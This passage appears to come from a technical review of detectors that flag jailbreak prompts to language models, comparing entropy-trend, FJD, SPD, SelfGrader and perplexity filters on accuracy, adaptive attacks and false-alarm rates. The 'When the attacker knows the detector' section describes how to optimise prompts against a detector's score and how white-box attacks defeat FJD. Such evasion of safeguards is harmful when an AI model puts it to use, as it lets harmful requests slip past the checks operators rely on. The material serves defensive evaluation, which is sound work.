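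At a layer about 69% of the way through each network, monotonicity had an average AUC of 0.941 on both Llama and Qwen3, and 0.759 on Gemma. Kendall's τ averaged 0.798 on Llama, 0.752 on Qwen3 and 0.796 on Gemma. The average level of entropy was less dependable, with an AUC of 0.889 on Qwen3 but 0.669 on Llama and 0.617 on Gemma in one comparison. Nikolenko and colleagues also report that the trend signal weakens at the final layer. The AUC for Kendall's τ fell to 0.458 there on Gemma, but it fell by only 0.009 on Qwen3.

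The paper calls its harmful prompts jailbreaks, but they come from collections of harmful requests (AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT) rather than from attacks such as GCG. The study also does not establish whether any prompt obtained a harmful answer, which it acknowledges. Its results are therefore about telling harmful requests from ordinary ones. The Llama and Gemma versions were base models, so their scores can't reflect much refusal training.

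Even that distinction may partly reflect style. When Nikolenko and colleagues replaced the ordinary benign prompts with harmless ones written to resemble harmful requests, the average AUC for monotonicity fell to 0.348 on Llama, 0.347 on Qwen3 and 0.436 on Gemma. For one pair of datasets on Llama it was 0.09, an almost complete reversal. They interpret this as evidence that the score captures how a prompt is constructed, not whether it is harmful. Length is another plausible explanation, since a trend over ten tokens behaves differently from one over two hundred. They leave comparisons with simple length and topic baselines to future work. They describe the result as a diagnostic finding and give no threshold or false-alarm rate.

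### When the attacker knows the detector

All of these tests used prompts that someone had written or optimised to get past the model, with no thought for the detector. An attacker who knows the detector has a second goal, and a score computed from the model's probabilities is fairly easy to combine with the first one. The score varies smoothly with the logits, and the logits vary smoothly with the model's internal representation of the prompt. In principle, the attacker can therefore work out how a small change to the prompt's representation affects the score, just as for the target's likelihood, and look for prompts that do well on the sum

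L + λD

where L is the attack loss, D measures how suspicious the prompt looks to the detector, and λ sets their relative importance. A yes-or-no alarm has no useful gradient, but the score behind it usually does. Gradients aren't strictly necessary either, since searches that pick candidates at random can do nearly as well as GCG.

How much this helps depends on whether the two terms conflict. They largely don't for a detector that flags low first-token confidence, because once the target is more likely than the refusal, raising its probability further helps the attack both succeed and avoid detection.

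Chen and colleagues tested FJD on Vicuna-7B against an attack aimed at the detector. When the attacker had full access to the model and the detector, the AUC was 0.476, slightly worse than chance, compared with 0.725 for ordinary GCG prompts. The AUC was 0.902 when they prepared the attack on Llama 2 and then used it on Vicuna, and 0.889 when they prepared it on Guanaco.

They take the second result as evidence that the detector is robust to transferred attacks, which they consider the more realistic threat. But both figures are higher than for ordinary GCG prompts optimised on Vicuna itself, so the transferred prompts were easier to detect than those from an attack that ignored the detector. This is probably because a suffix optimised on one model doesn't shift another model's probabilities as far. The AUC also doesn't show how many of the transferred prompts still produced harmful answers.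 The protection depends on the attacker not having the model, which an operator serving an open-weight model can't assume. Chen and colleagues suggest keeping the detector secret, but that helps only until someone guesses what it measures.

SPD, by contrast, withstood the equivalent test. Candogan and colleagues ran an attack on Llama 2 designed to succeed without causing the change in the model's output distribution that SPD detects. It never succeeded within 500 steps on any request they tried, while the ordinary attack usually needed between 20 and 300. They suggest that a harmful answer is so unnatural for an aligned model that it may be impossible to produce one without causing this change.

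That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. A failed evasion shows only that one particular search failed, and a different attack might still succeed. The attack also did not target the trained classifier's own decision, and it ran on Llama 2, where SPD separates the two groups almost perfectly. Vicuna, with its 12% false-alarm rate, would have been a harder test for the detector.

Zhang and colleagues tried several kinds of adaptive attack on SelfGrader. One used random search to look for a suffix that would make the detector allow the prompt, but none of its prompts got through. The same attack got 47.1% of its prompts past Llama Guard, a separate model trained to classify content as safe or unsafe. Prompts containing instructions to the grader did slightly better against SelfGrader, with 5.33% passing. SelfGrader's defence also stayed stable against attacks in which language models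 revised the prompt after seeing responses from the target and the detector.

These tests are more varied than those FJD or SPD received. A plausible reason for the good result is that the attacker has to find one text that the model obeys as a request and also grades as harmless when asked to judge it, and those goals may well conflict. But random search is weaker than an attack that can follow the gradient of the score, so the result isn't directly comparable with the white-box test that defeated FJD. Nikolenko and colleagues leave adaptive attacks on the entropy trend to future work.

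### Thresholds and false alarms in use

These detectors require different levels of access to a model. FJD needs only the probability of the most likely token, which some commercial interfaces return. SPD can work with five tokens per position, but this restriction reduced the share of attacks it detected on Vicuna from 93.7% to 78.9%. SelfGrader needs the logits of particular tokens, but a separate open-weight model can do the grading. The entropy trend requires the network's internal states. A company running its own model has all of this access, but a business that builds on someone else's model may be able to use few of these detectors.

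The detector has to fit the model. Chen and colleagues tuned a temperature for each model, Candogan and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each, and Nikolenko and colleagues had to reverse the sign for Gemma. SelfGrader's fixed threshold of 50 is an advantage, but its graded examples have to match the operator's policy. A detector's threshold also has to fit the prompts people send, as the coding tasks on Vicuna show.

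Even a well-fitted detector can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Let π be the share of prompts that are attacks, t the share of attacks detected and f the share of benign prompts flagged. The share of alarms that are real attacks is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

In Chen and colleagues' tests on Vicuna-7B, the perplexity filter detected 97.2% of GCG attacks and flagged 3.8% of benign prompts, with an AUC of 0.986. At these rates, if a service received a million prompts and one in a thousand was a GCG attack, the filter would detect about 972 of the 1,000 attacks and flag about 38,000 benign prompts.

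| | Prompts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GCG attacks | 1,000 | 972 |
| Benign prompts | 999,000 | about 38,000 |

About 2.5% of the alarms are real, or one in 40. For half of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% without the detector missing more attacks. The AUC gives almost no information about whether a detector can do this, because it averages over all thresholds, while the operator cares about only a tiny part of that range.

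Among the detectors here, only SPD on Llama 2 comes close, with one false alarm in 2,400 benign test prompts. Even if those prompts were representative of real traffic, the true rate could be as high as about 0.2%. At that rate, roughly two-thirds of the alarms would be false. Confirming a rate below 0.1% would take many thousands of benign prompts, including the code, translations and awkward but harmless questions on which these detectors do worst.

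Whether this matters depends on what an alarm does. If it blocks the user, wrongly refusing 38,000 prompts per million would be a serious problem. If it only sends the prompt to a slower and more accurate check, the perplexity filter reduces that check's workload from a million prompts to 39,000 while missing 28 of the 1,000 GCG attacks. The filter would still miss most of the hand-written attacks.
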